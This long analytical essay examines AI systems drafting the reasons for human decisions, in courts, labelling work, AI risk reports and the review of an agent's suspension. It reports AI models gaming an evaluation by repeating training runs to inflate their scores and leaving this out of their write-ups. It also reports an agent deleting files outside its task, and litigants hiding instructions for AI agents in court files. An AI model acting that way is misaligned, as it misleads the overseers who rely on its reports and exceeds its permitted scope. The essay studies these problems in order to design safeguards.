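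A closer test would record people's decisions, then randomly give them the AI's independent answer, a draft in favour of their own answer, or just more time. Researchers would have to hide the recorded decision from the model giving the independent answer. In a sample of 58 cases from the GPT-4 trial, Everett and colleagues found that the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, but in only 3% when the model had. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it was instructed to ignore them. So a reviewer who shares a decision and then asks the model for an independent answer may get something much like a draft in favour of that decision.

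## Courts in which judges decide and AI drafts the reasons

Shenzhen's courts, which serve a Chinese city of about 17 million people, have used a decide-first workflow since 2024, on a far larger scale than any experiment. According to Liu and Li, a judge makes an initial decision, a large language model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning to make the final judgment. They think this is arguably the first time any court has systematically used a language model to generate its opinions.

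### The Shenzhen system

The courts launched the system in June 2024. According to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, it supports case filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and it cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. Within months, judges had used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. That figure seems to count use at any stage, so the model may have written the reasons in a smaller share of cases. The Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, which works with the court, puts the total at more than 600,000 cases (SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*).

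AI may influence even the judge's initial decision, because the system also analyses the facts, picks out the key issues and finds similar cases. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told reporters that it prompted her to ask more pointed questions at trial. In one case it flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which helped her resolve a long dispute in a single hearing.

That is a benefit, but it makes the later draft harder to check. If the system misses an issue before the hearing, the judge may never consider it, and the draft will probably leave it out too. Comparing the draft with the judge's own view of the case would then not reveal the omission.

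The court announced that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three per working day (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). That was 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the provincial average. Courts in dozens more Chinese cities are due to get the system.

These are the court's own figures. A rise of 249 implies 495 cases per judge in 2024, but Newsgd reported an average of nearly 600 when the system was new. Measured from 600, the increase is about a quarter instead of a half, although the two averages may count cases differently. Staffing may also have changed, since in the system's first three months the average judge finished 48.5% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the courts as a whole finished only 31% more.

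Even a perfectly measured caseload wouldn't show whether AI drafts change judges' decisions. Judges could get through 744 cases a year because drafting is faster, or because they spend less time deciding.

### How a draft could reinforce a judge's mistake

Liu and Li predict, based on behavioural research, that this way of working may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu explains more simply that a judge with a convenient tool may write and think less thoroughly, and has less reason to reflect because the tool will write "anything you want".

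Liu found in 2018 that judges who wrote reasons before deciding were less biased. Suppose a tenant deserves 10,000 yuan in damages, but the judge dislikes the landlord and provisionally awards 12,000. If the judge had to write the reasons, they might struggle to justify the extra 2,000 and reduce the award to 10,500. If AI drafts the reasons, the judge doesn't have to look for a justification, and the award stays at 12,000. The draft hasn't changed the judge's mind, but the award is now wrong by 2,000 yuan instead of 500.

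The draft could also make the error worse. If it describes the landlord's conduct harshly, the judge might raise the award to 13,000. Comparing awards before and after the judge reads the draft would detect this increase, but not a correction that the draft prevented.

Reinforcement would affect the judge's confidence, the points still open, or the judge's willingness to reconsider when new evidence arrives. It can't make a yes-or-no decision more extreme, since a landlord is either liable or not.

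Reinforcing judges' first decisions is harmful overall only if their second thoughts tend to be better. Suppose judges who write alone would change 40 decisions in every 1,000, 30 of them for the better and 10 for the worse. If AI drafts prevented half of each, the court would make 10 more wrong decisions. If 20 of the changes had been for the better and 20 for the worse, preventing half of each would alter the outcome for the parties in 20 cases but leave the number of wrong decisions the same.

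### The experiment with judges

Liu and Li tested their prediction in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. Their experiment comes closer than any other research on AI drafting to testing whether a draft that supports a judge's own decision changes what the judge concludes.

The experiment does not prove that AI drafting makes judges more biased. The HKU Bulletin article says that one line of Liu's research "has found" that AI may reinforce judicial bias, but that wording is too strong for mixed evidence. The stronger support for that prediction still comes from Liu's earlier experiments, in which no AI wrote anything.

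The argument for delegation requires drafts to have no meaningful effect on decisions, and the mixed evidence doesn't establish that either. Reinforcement might affect only some kinds of case, raise judges' confidence without changing their rulings, or be too small for one experiment to measure reliably.

Small effects would be very hard to detect in this setting. Suppose 10% of decisions are wrong when judges write alone and 15% are wrong when an AI drafts for them. If each judge decided one case, an experiment would need about 680 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total of about 1,360 is more than the 1,173 judges in Shenzhen's courts when the system was new. Fewer judges would be needed if each decided several cases, but a fairly large study could still miss a 50% increase in wrong decisions.

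Liu and Li also argue that the three-step pattern is typical and will last however good AI becomes, because judges are accountable for judgments and machines are not. Accountability is a good reason to expect judges to keep signing judgments, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep deciding before AI drafts the reasons, because a judge can be just as accountable for a ruling that a model suggested. A judge with three cases to finish that day would also save more time by asking the model for an outcome along with the reasons.

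### Shenzhen's rules for judges

Liu (刘) has since helped the Shenzhen court and three research institutions write guidelines on AI agents in the judicial field, set out in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026). Their basic rule is that the judge decides and the agent executes. The judge must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins.

The guidelines warn against simply ordering an agent to "generate the judgment", which would skip the steps between the evidence and the result. They also tell developers to build software that blocks requests for a suggested ruling and requires a judge to confirm every key decision.

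A judge who follows these rules leaves far fewer points undecided than a reviewer who types "Deleted files outside its task". This would bring premise 1 of the delegation argument, that the decision is complete before drafting starts, much closer to the truth. The ban on suggested rulings should also keep the AI from drafting before the judge decides.

Neither rule does much to stop a draft from reinforcing a judge's mistake. A judge can expressly settle every fact and legal point, get one of them wrong, and receive a well-argued draft that supports the mistake. The block on suggested rulings might even make the mistake harder to catch. To see the best argument for the other side, a judge would have to ask for reasons that support a different outcome, and the software might block the request.

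孟 and 刘 also warn that people in a lawsuit could hide instructions to an AI agent in the documents, images or recordings they submit, and the agent might follow them. The draft would then depart from the judge's decision because a litigant intended it to, rather than because of an ordinary model error. For this reason, the guidelines say that courts should generally not feed raw case files directly to an agent.

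### A trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan

Shenzhen introduced its system without a control group. A larger study in Pakistan had one, although it tested a general assistant instead of a decide-first workflow. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant, and six lectures on how to use it.
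- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and got no assistant.

JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asked a question, it searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gave the model the ten passages that matched best. Judges who attended the lectures sent JudgeGPT about 212 more prompts each than the control group, while those who had only the general course sent about 25 more.

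The study is a rare record of what judges ask for, because the researchers could read these prompts. In nearly 60% of them, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have settled the conclusion and wanted the model to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges asked the model to assess what the right decision would be, produce the reasoning or write an order, without giving it much input.

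So Pakistani judges delegated substantive questions to AI about as often as they asked for help with something they had already decided. This counts against the idea that judges will naturally settle into the Shenzhen pattern, but the number of prompts is an imperfect guide. A judge might ask ten legal questions before requesting one draft, and that draft could matter more than all ten answers.

The lectures seem to have moved judges towards deciding first and then asking the AI to carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues see this as a good sign because it keeps the judge in charge. It is probably better than asking a chatbot who should win. But Liu and Li expect AI to reinforce the judge's decision in this situation, and the trial did not measure whether judges became more attached to their decisions.

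### Effects on caseloads, quality and bias

Districts resolved more cases when more of their judges had early access to both JudgeGPT and the lectures. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

This estimate is less direct than the size of the trial suggests. The court records end in December 2024, and the control group didn't start its course until 2025. The researchers therefore compared districts with different shares of early-trained judges, instead of comparing the three groups. If a fifth of the judges produced the entire gain, each must have resolved over 30% more cases. That is a large increase for a tool they didn't use often. After 40 weeks, judges who had attended the lectures had each sent a little over 200 prompts, while the average judge would have decided roughly 1,000 cases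 in that time.

To check whether speed had lowered quality, Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals and at about 4,000 judgments that participants had written before and after the trial.

| What the researchers measured | Result | A change in decisions that it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | Less than 1% lower in districts with more trained judges | The wrong side loses and doesn't appeal |
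| Length, readability and number of legal arguments | No clear change | A clear, full judgment rests on a fact the judge never found |
| Overall quality, with GPT comparing each judge's earlier and later judgments | Later judgment better in 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the lectures, and 42% for the control group | A persuasive judgment supports the wrong result |
| Biased language about women or religion | No clear change | A biased ruling in neutral language |

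Two experienced Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which judgment was which, agreed with GPT's choice about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (about 73%). This supports the quality comparison, but the judges supplied the judgments as part of their course and may have chosen ones they were proud of. A model may also prefer prose that another model helped to write.

The researchers tested for bias by scoring the language of each judgment and adjusting for which way the decision went. If JudgeGPT had led judges to rule against women more often while describing them politely, the score might not have changed. The researchers accept that they can't rule out every form of bias in decisions.

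They also looked mainly for prejudice about gender and religion, which a model might add or remove across many cases. The reinforcement that Liu and Li predict would strengthen whatever view the judge already held of a case. One judge might become too harsh on a landlord and another too lenient, leaving the average unchanged.

### Why stable appeal rates don't show that decisions were unaffected

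AI drafts could change hundreds of outcomes without changing the appeal rate, which measures how often people challenge decisions. In an ordinary civil case, one side loses whatever the judge decides. If a draft leads the judge to rule for the landlord instead of the tenant, the tenant now has a reason to appeal and the landlord no longer does.

Wrong decisions should attract more appeals than correct ones. But appealing takes money and time, and the loser has to believe they might win. A fluent judgment that answers every argument could persuade someone with a good case to give up. A fall in appeals might therefore mean that judges are making better decisions, or only that their decisions look harder to overturn.

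Too few cases may have involved an AI draft for any effect to appear in the district figures. Each trained judge sent about 200 prompts in 40 weeks, and about 40 of these asked for help with a conclusion the judge had already reached. Those requests covered at most about 40 of the judge's roughly 1,000 cases. Only a fifth of judges in the median district had this access, so the share across the district was at most about 8 in every 1,000 cases.

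Suppose the AI led to the wrong result in all 8, and the losers were twice as likely as usual to appeal. If people normally appeal 20 decisions in 1,000, the rate would rise to 20.16. Mehmood and colleagues estimated a fall of about the same size, 0.15 appeals per 1,000 cases, which they regard as only suggestive. The appeal figures are good evidence that JudgeGPT didn't cause a general collapse in quality, but the effect that matters here would be too small to show up in them.

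The study also counted only appeals to other judges in the same trial courts. Appeals to Pakistan's High Courts take years, so the researchers don't yet know how many decisions will be reversed. Reversals would be more informative than appeals because they require another judge to find a mistake. But reviewing judges often defer to the original judge on discretionary points, such as the amount of an award, which a draft is most likely to settle unnoticed.

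The best argument for JudgeGPT is that the alternative isn't very good. Before the trial, the average participant decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on research and writing, or a little over half an hour per case. Judge Wald thought that writing an explanation in a hurry rarely made a judge reconsider. If she was right, these judges would lose little by handing over some of the writing, and people whose cases have been waiting for years could benefit.

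### Use in other courts

The share of judges who draft with AI varies widely by country and depends on what researchers count. Hardly any of the US federal judges surveyed in December 2025 drafted case documents with AI. In Pakistan, 55% of the judges in the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, called themselves frequent users of generative AI in a follow-up survey, so the control group was not a group without AI. These judges had signed up for a course on technology, so they may be keener on AI than other judges, and the survey question didn't cover what they used it for.

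After a voting rights trial, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, tested AI tools in his chambers on tasks that included summarising evidence and drafting factual findings. He describes the tests in an article for Judicature, where he also warns other judges not to upload confidential material carelessly.

Factual findings contain more open points than almost any other part of a judgment. A judge can leave a long trial knowing which side should win without having decided which of two witnesses to believe about a meeting, or whether a delay was deliberate. The draft has to address each point. In the 1983 case from Maine, the winning side's lawyer settled such points. A model would have to settle them without having been in the courtroom when the witnesses testified.

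Sir Colin Birss, a judge in England and Wales who once put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October. It covers how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement allows AI to support the work of the courts but not to replace judicial decision-making.

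### Courts that forbid AI drafting and courts that allow it

Many courts have adopted a similar arrangement, in which judges decide and AI helps with drafting. India's Supreme Court has proposed draft regulations that would prohibit using AI to reach decisions (Bakshi, 2026). In March 2026, China's top judge warned against relying too much on AI and said that only judges bear responsibility for judgments (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese courts nevertheless use AI widely to draft documents.

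A ban on letting AI decide cases leaves open whether it may write the reasons. In a decide-first workflow, the judge formally decides before the AI drafts, so the judge can comply with the ban and still receive a draft in which the AI has set the amount or chosen between two witnesses. Whether that counts as deciding depends on premise 2 of the delegation argument, that drafting only expresses a decision.

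Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines on AI after the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March that a judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). Under the guidelines, judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess whether a witness is credible, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. They must not use a tool at all if doing so would have the effect of deciding anything.

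This last rule would have covered the "seven days" in the suspension case.

Lee, a Canadian lawyer, defends the Quebec approach on grounds of judicial independence. Canada's constitution guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, so nobody outside the court may influence the judge. Lee thinks it would be strange to let a system play any part in such a hearing when even its designers can't follow its reasoning. This argument doesn't depend on proof that AI drafts make decisions worse, so Liu and Li's mixed result doesn't weaken it. But anyone who makes it has to explain why a law clerk's draft is acceptable. A plausible answer is that the clerk works for the court and can explain what they wrote.

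Allowing a model to rephrase what a judge has written is probably less safe than it looks, because the model can remove a word like "perhaps" even when told to correct only the grammar. A judge who wrote that a witness was "perhaps mistaken" would want to notice if "perhaps" was gone.

Courts that permit AI drafting mostly argue that judges remain responsible and that too many people are waiting for decisions. Zhao Juhua, the president of Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court, says that the judge makes the ruling and that the system makes the process traceable. Traceability is an advantage over a human assistant, whose conversations with the judge usually leave no record. A court that kept both the judge's initial decision and the first draft could later see which points came from the model.

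Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had about 2.26 million cases pending in 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves the court system about $38 in salaries for additional judges. This estimate assumes that the gain in resolved cases is real, but even a much smaller gain would be valuable to a court that can't hire more judges. A rule like Quebec's has fewer drawbacks where judges have time to write their own reasons.

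A South African case from before language models suggests a middle position. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), the lawyer Dario Milo recalls helping the arbitrator Peter Reynolds with a commercial dispute in 1999. Milo wrote the first draft of the award from Reynolds's views and instructions, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive edits. The losing company argued that Reynolds had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, which could include preparing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction.

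People who go to court don't choose their judge or agree on how the judge will work, so this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to an AI. A court could partly address this by telling both sides in advance that a model will draft the reasons and letting them object. The company in Milo's case found out about the draft only because it appeared on Reynolds's bill.

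## Designing and testing oversight in which people decide and AI drafts

Like judges, AI companies give written reasons for their decisions. They publish why they released a model, rated its risks as they did, or treated an incident as minor or serious. Many other people label model outputs, for instance as harmful, and developers use those labels to train and test later models. A person doing any of this work could make the decision and have a model write the reasons, or could simply approve an answer that a model proposes.

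### Decisions about AI that need written reasons

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is an incident review, much like the memo in the suspension case. It describes unintended actions by the company's model, Claude, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". This is the same kind of finding as "limited harm", and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved. If a model drafted a review like this, a person would need to judge the impact before drafting began.

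Release decisions have open points too, beyond the choice between yes and no. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company released the model with a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around its safeguards, while it works on reducing false alarms. The margin lasts until that work is done rather than until a fixed date. The suspension memo could have set the length of the suspension the same way.

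A risk report rates how likely a company's models are to cause serious harm and gives the argument for that rating. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for one type of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was uncertain. People therefore chose a rating that the written argument alone didn't require, and a model given only that argument might well have kept the lower one.

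No leading laboratory seems to have said publicly that models draft its risk reports. Anthropic does disclose that Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, Claude replied that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' behaviour. Anthropic published the report anyway, though it called the criticisms fair and said some of them deserved more attention than it had time to give.

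AI drafting may be happening even though nobody has announced it. Claude writes most of the code in Anthropic's products, and staff who use it for code may also use it for prose.

Outside reviewers of a risk report often have only its text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, is based solely on the August report itself. Reviewers with only the text can find a weak argument, but they have little chance of noticing a fact that a draft left out.

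### Approving a model's labels

Labelling is useful for studying approval because researchers can compare thousands of small decisions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 paid online workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main task used conversations about the pandemic in New York, and workers chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers labelled alone, while others saw a model's suggested labels, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

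Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, at least three of the five people applied only 40% of the labels it had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. With the labels already highlighted, the share that all five people applied rose from 8% to 38%. Seeing suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with about 54 for unaided workers, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the labels were.

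GPT-4's suggestions would have changed what a researcher learned from the conversations. Unaided workers found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw the suggestions as text found 19, which made a rare motive look common.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to calculate GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its own labels were the same. A company would make the same mistake if it judged a drafting tool by how much of its text reviewers keep.

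The workers weren't necessarily wrong to follow GPT-4. The themes were subjective, and people working alone may have overlooked some that the model spotted. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about their speakers, people were nearly always right when they applied a label but often missed about half the sentences that deserved it. These figures come from sentences chosen because of disagreement, so people probably missed a smaller share overall. Still, the model correctly caught sentences that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian".

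The project shows annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own judgments. That way, the team keeps a record of what each person thought and can still use the model to find what they missed.

### Models that describe their own work

In the suspension case, the model that drafts the memo had no part in deleting the files. But a company could also ask an agent to write up its own work, and a person might then rely on that account to judge the work.

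*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a technique for training AI. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

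Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published, but 15% in a fairer comparison. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reimplementing the published technique, but didn't mention this.

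According to Owen and Bye, Sol's and Fable 5's write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The problem was what the models left out, so someone could have checked every sentence and found nothing false. Likewise, if the agent in the suspension case wrote its own incident report, it might accurately list every old test file it cleared and never mention the neighbouring folder. The reviewer needs to read the activity log, which the agent didn't write.

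In the test, these models had to find something that worked. A drafting model explains somebody else's decision, so it has less reason to exaggerate its own success. But it is instructed to justify that decision, which could lead to similar omissions.

### What EU law requires of the person

Two EU laws can make it legally important whether a person really made a decision. One is the AI Act, which puts extra duties on systems used for certain sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit, public benefits and helping judges apply the law. Under Article 6(3), a system on this list can avoid those duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify, for example, if it only improves the result of a completed human activity. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

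This condition is close to the first two premises of the delegation argument, that drafting only expresses a finished decision. The case for the exemption is good if a tool tidies the wording of a finished judgment, but much weaker if the tool turns one line into a page of reasons and chooses an amount of compensation.

Article 14 requires developers to design systems that aren't exempt so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. General warnings about slanted text didn't help people in the co-writing experiments, so making reviewers aware of the bias may not make them any better at resisting it.

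Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

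A final human signature is therefore not enough to show that a human decided. The ruling was about a score the lender received before deciding, so it doesn't apply directly to a draft that an official sees after making a provisional decision. But if an official decides to cut someone's benefits and takes the amount from a draft, a court could reasonably ask how strongly the official drew on the draft for that amount. The official would find this much easier to answer if they had recorded a figure before seeing the draft.

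Neither law is likely to affect the suspension of an agent that deletes test files. If the agent screened job applicants instead, the power to stop it would be part of the oversight that Article 14 requires.

### A workflow for the suspension

Several safeguards could make it harder for a draft to change the reviewer's decision unnoticed. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but nobody seems to have tested them all together.

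The reviewer starts by listing a few reasons for and against suspending the agent. It left its task and could do so again this afternoon, but its instructions were vague about folders, and the other team may have backups. Writing "may have backups" makes it obvious that the reviewer doesn't know, so they message the other team. A long list is probably not worth the time. Writing reasons first seemed to help Liu's judges, but so did waiting a minute, and listing reasons barely helped the Swedish judges.

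Next, the reviewer records the outcome, their confidence and every open point. The record might read: "Suspend, 75% sure. Duration undecided. Harm unknown until the other team replies. Permissions undecided." Mor Naaman, who co-authored the co-writing studies, follows a simpler version of this step. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that he writes down his own thoughts first, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

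People who answer before seeing an AI's answer tend to rely on it less, which helps only when the AI is wrong. Recording open points is a separate idea without direct evidence, and reviewers can't list points they haven't thought of. The company could help by writing a standard checklist for suspensions, covering duration, permissions, harm and the conditions for switching the agent back on. The form must also accept "undecided" as an answer.

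The reviewer then asks the model for a memo that leaves undecided points blank, and for a separate list of weak steps in the reasoning. The sentence about duration should read, "The agent is suspended for [undecided]." One weak step might be that a suspension won't prevent further deletions if the agent returns with the same permissions.

Models don't reliably follow such instructions, as Röttger found when trying to make them preserve a writer's stance. Blanks are easier to verify, though, because a simple program could highlight any number or date in the draft that isn't in the record. It would catch "seven days" but not "limited harm", which the reviewer would have to look for.

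The evidence on whether models report weak links is mixed. Sol and Fable 5 knew about the main weakness in their results and largely left it out of their write-ups, while Claude Mythos 5 found real weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report when that was its only task. This tentatively suggests having a separate model, or at least a new conversation, look for weak links instead of relying on the model that wrote the memo. But Mythos 5 could also compare the report with Anthropic's internal records, so a model with one line of grounds and an activity log would have less to check against.

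The reviewer also requests a draft for the opposite outcome, keeping the agent running. The request should be made in a new conversation that doesn't include the reviewer's decision, because in the trial with doctors, GPT-4's diagnoses sometimes followed the doctors' own. The draft might include a reason to restrict the agent instead of suspending it, such as that test files will fill the disk within two days if nothing clears them. Volokh and Re propose similar drafts for courts, and car experts' estimates moved less towards an anchor after they discussed reasons against it. But an opposing draft could also introduce numbers, so it needs blanks in their place too.

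Before opening either draft, the reviewer writes the decisive paragraph, which explains why the facts lead to this outcome. It can be short: "I am suspending the agent because it deleted files it had no reason to touch and we don't know why. It stays off until we do." The second sentence sets the duration better than "seven days" would, because the reviewer had to think about what the suspension was for.

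Judges' accounts of writing, Liu's delegation experiment and Röttger's study support this step. In Röttger's study, the distortions were smaller when people had supplied a full paragraph. We don't know whether writing one paragraph gives most of the benefit of writing the whole memo. It may when a decision depends on a single argument, but may not when it depends on ten findings of fact.

Finally, the reviewer compares the finished memo with the record. For each difference, they either write a line explaining why they now accept it or remove it. In the original suspension case, this comparison would have revealed both "limited harm" and "seven days". This is easier than searching a fluent memo for mistakes, which the doctors often missed. But it can't reveal a consideration missing from both the record and the memo.

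The table gives an invented estimate of how long each step would take.

| Step | Extra minutes | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| List considerations for and against | 3 | Tested on judges without AI, with mixed results |
| Record outcome, confidence and open points | 2 | Answering first is tested; recording open points is inferred |
| Fill the blanks and read the weak links | 2 | Inferred, and models have ignored similar instructions |
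| Read a draft for the opposite outcome | 4 | Inferred from research on anchors |
| Write the decisive paragraph | 5 | Inferred from judges' accounts and research on delegation |
| Compare the memo with the record | 2 | Inferred |

### Testing whether drafts prevent changes of mind

An organisation could run an experiment to find out whether AI drafting changes its own decisions. Suppose a company has 600 incidents in which a reviewer must either suspend an agent or leave it running. For each one, the reviewer records a provisional decision, and a computer then randomly picks whether the reviewer writes the reasons or a model drafts them. The reviewer then signs a final decision, which may differ from the provisional one.

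Of the 300 decisions with self-written reasons, reviewers reverse 42, or 14%. Of the 300 with AI-drafted reasons, they reverse 18, or 6%. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 300 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 300) ≈ 0.024

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The uncertainty could be larger than this interval suggests if only a few reviewers decided all the cases, because each reviewer's decisions tend to be similar. Randomly assigning cases within each reviewer's workload would reduce this problem.

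A result like this would refute premise 4, the claim that writing the reasons oneself wouldn't have changed the decision. Reviewers changed their minds 24 more times when they did the writing. But the reversal rates don't show whether those changes made the decisions better or worse, since both rows of this table fit the same rates.

| Self-written reasons: errors corrected and introduced | AI-drafted reasons: errors corrected and introduced | Group with more correct decisions at the end |
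|---|---|---|
| 32 corrected, 10 introduced | 12 corrected, 6 introduced | Self-written, by 16 |
| 21 corrected, 21 introduced | 12 corrected, 6 introduced | AI-drafted, by 6 |

To find out which row is closer to the truth, the company needs other experienced people to judge the cases again. They should use the activity log and any other evidence, without seeing the provisional or final decision or the memo. Otherwise a persuasive memo could influence them as easily as it did the reviewer. They also shouldn't know who wrote the reasons, in case they have strong views about AI.

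A model used for this job would still need blinding. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that evaluate other models' work and found that an earlier score reliably shifted the judgments of seven of them.

The panel doesn't have to judge all 600 cases. Random assignment should make the provisional decisions about equally good in both groups, so any difference in final quality has to come from the 60 reversals. The company should mix in some cases without a reversal, so the panel can't assume that every case it sees was reversed.

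Even so, the study is rather small for measuring quality. In the first row of the table, the self-writing group makes 16 more correct decisions per 300 cases, a difference of about 5 percentage points, but the interval runs from just above 0 to about 10. If the panel is wrong 15% of the time, the difference will appear to be about 4 points, and the company would need about 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few companies suspend that many agents, so several might have to pool their results.

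Reviewers should also rate their confidence again when they sign. If confidence rises more with AI drafts than without them, but the panel finds that the decisions made with drafts are not right more often, the drafts are causing reinforcement. The reversal rate would not capture this when the reviewer kept the original decision.

What the experiment measures depends on when reviewers learn who will write the reasons. If they learn only after recording a provisional decision, any difference between the groups comes from the writing and reading that follow. In daily use, however, they would know from the start that a model would draft the memo, and might think less carefully as a result. To include that effect, the company would have to tell reviewers at the start. The panel would then need to judge a random sample of final decisions from both groups, because the provisional decisions might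 no longer be equally good.

Reviewers could handle a third group of 300 cases using AI drafts with the full set of safeguards. If they corrected about as many errors as reviewers who wrote everything themselves, the company would have a good reason to keep the workflow. It could then remove one safeguard at a time to find out which ones matter.

### Testing how drafts fill open points

Because the reversal rate misses changes to open points, a second experiment should keep the outcome fixed and vary what the draft adds.

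Reviewers could make decisions on a set of past incidents, marking the duration as undecided where they had no number in mind. Each reviewer would then receive one of three memos, chosen at random. The memos would be identical except that one says "seven days", another says "thirty days", and the last leaves the duration blank. The company should use closed cases so that a randomly assigned number doesn't keep a real agent off for a month.

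Suppose the final memos average 9 days when the draft says seven and 17 days when it says thirty. The anchoring index is then

(17 − 9) / (30 − 7) = 8 / 23 ≈ 0.35

This would mean that the draft's number accounted for about a third of the difference. The memos with a blank show what reviewers choose when they supply a duration themselves. If final durations typically vary by about ten days, 100 cases per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-day difference.

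Since the numbers are unrelated to the cases, a shift like this would mean that premise 3 fails for this kind of point. A model's number might have a better basis in ordinary use, so the company should also compare the model's usual suggestions with how long investigations took.

The same method works for facts and omissions. Half the memos could describe the harm as "limited" and half could say that nobody has established it yet. Researchers would then count how many reviewers in each group contact the other team before signing. In another version, half the memos would mention the agent's permissions and half would leave them out, and researchers would count how many reviewers in each group restrict them. Researchers should vary these factors independently, because otherwise they could not tell whether "limited harm" or "seven days" had shortened the suspension.

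A week later, researchers could ask reviewers why they chose the duration, to see how many defend a randomly chosen number as their own.

### When the safeguards cost more than they save

In the invented estimate, the safeguards add 18 minutes to each decision. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to write a memo alone and 5 to request and check a draft, the draft saves 25 minutes, or 7 after the safeguards. If the memo would take only 15 minutes to write, the draft saves 10 minutes before the safeguards but takes 8 minutes longer with them, so the reviewer would be better off writing the memo alone.

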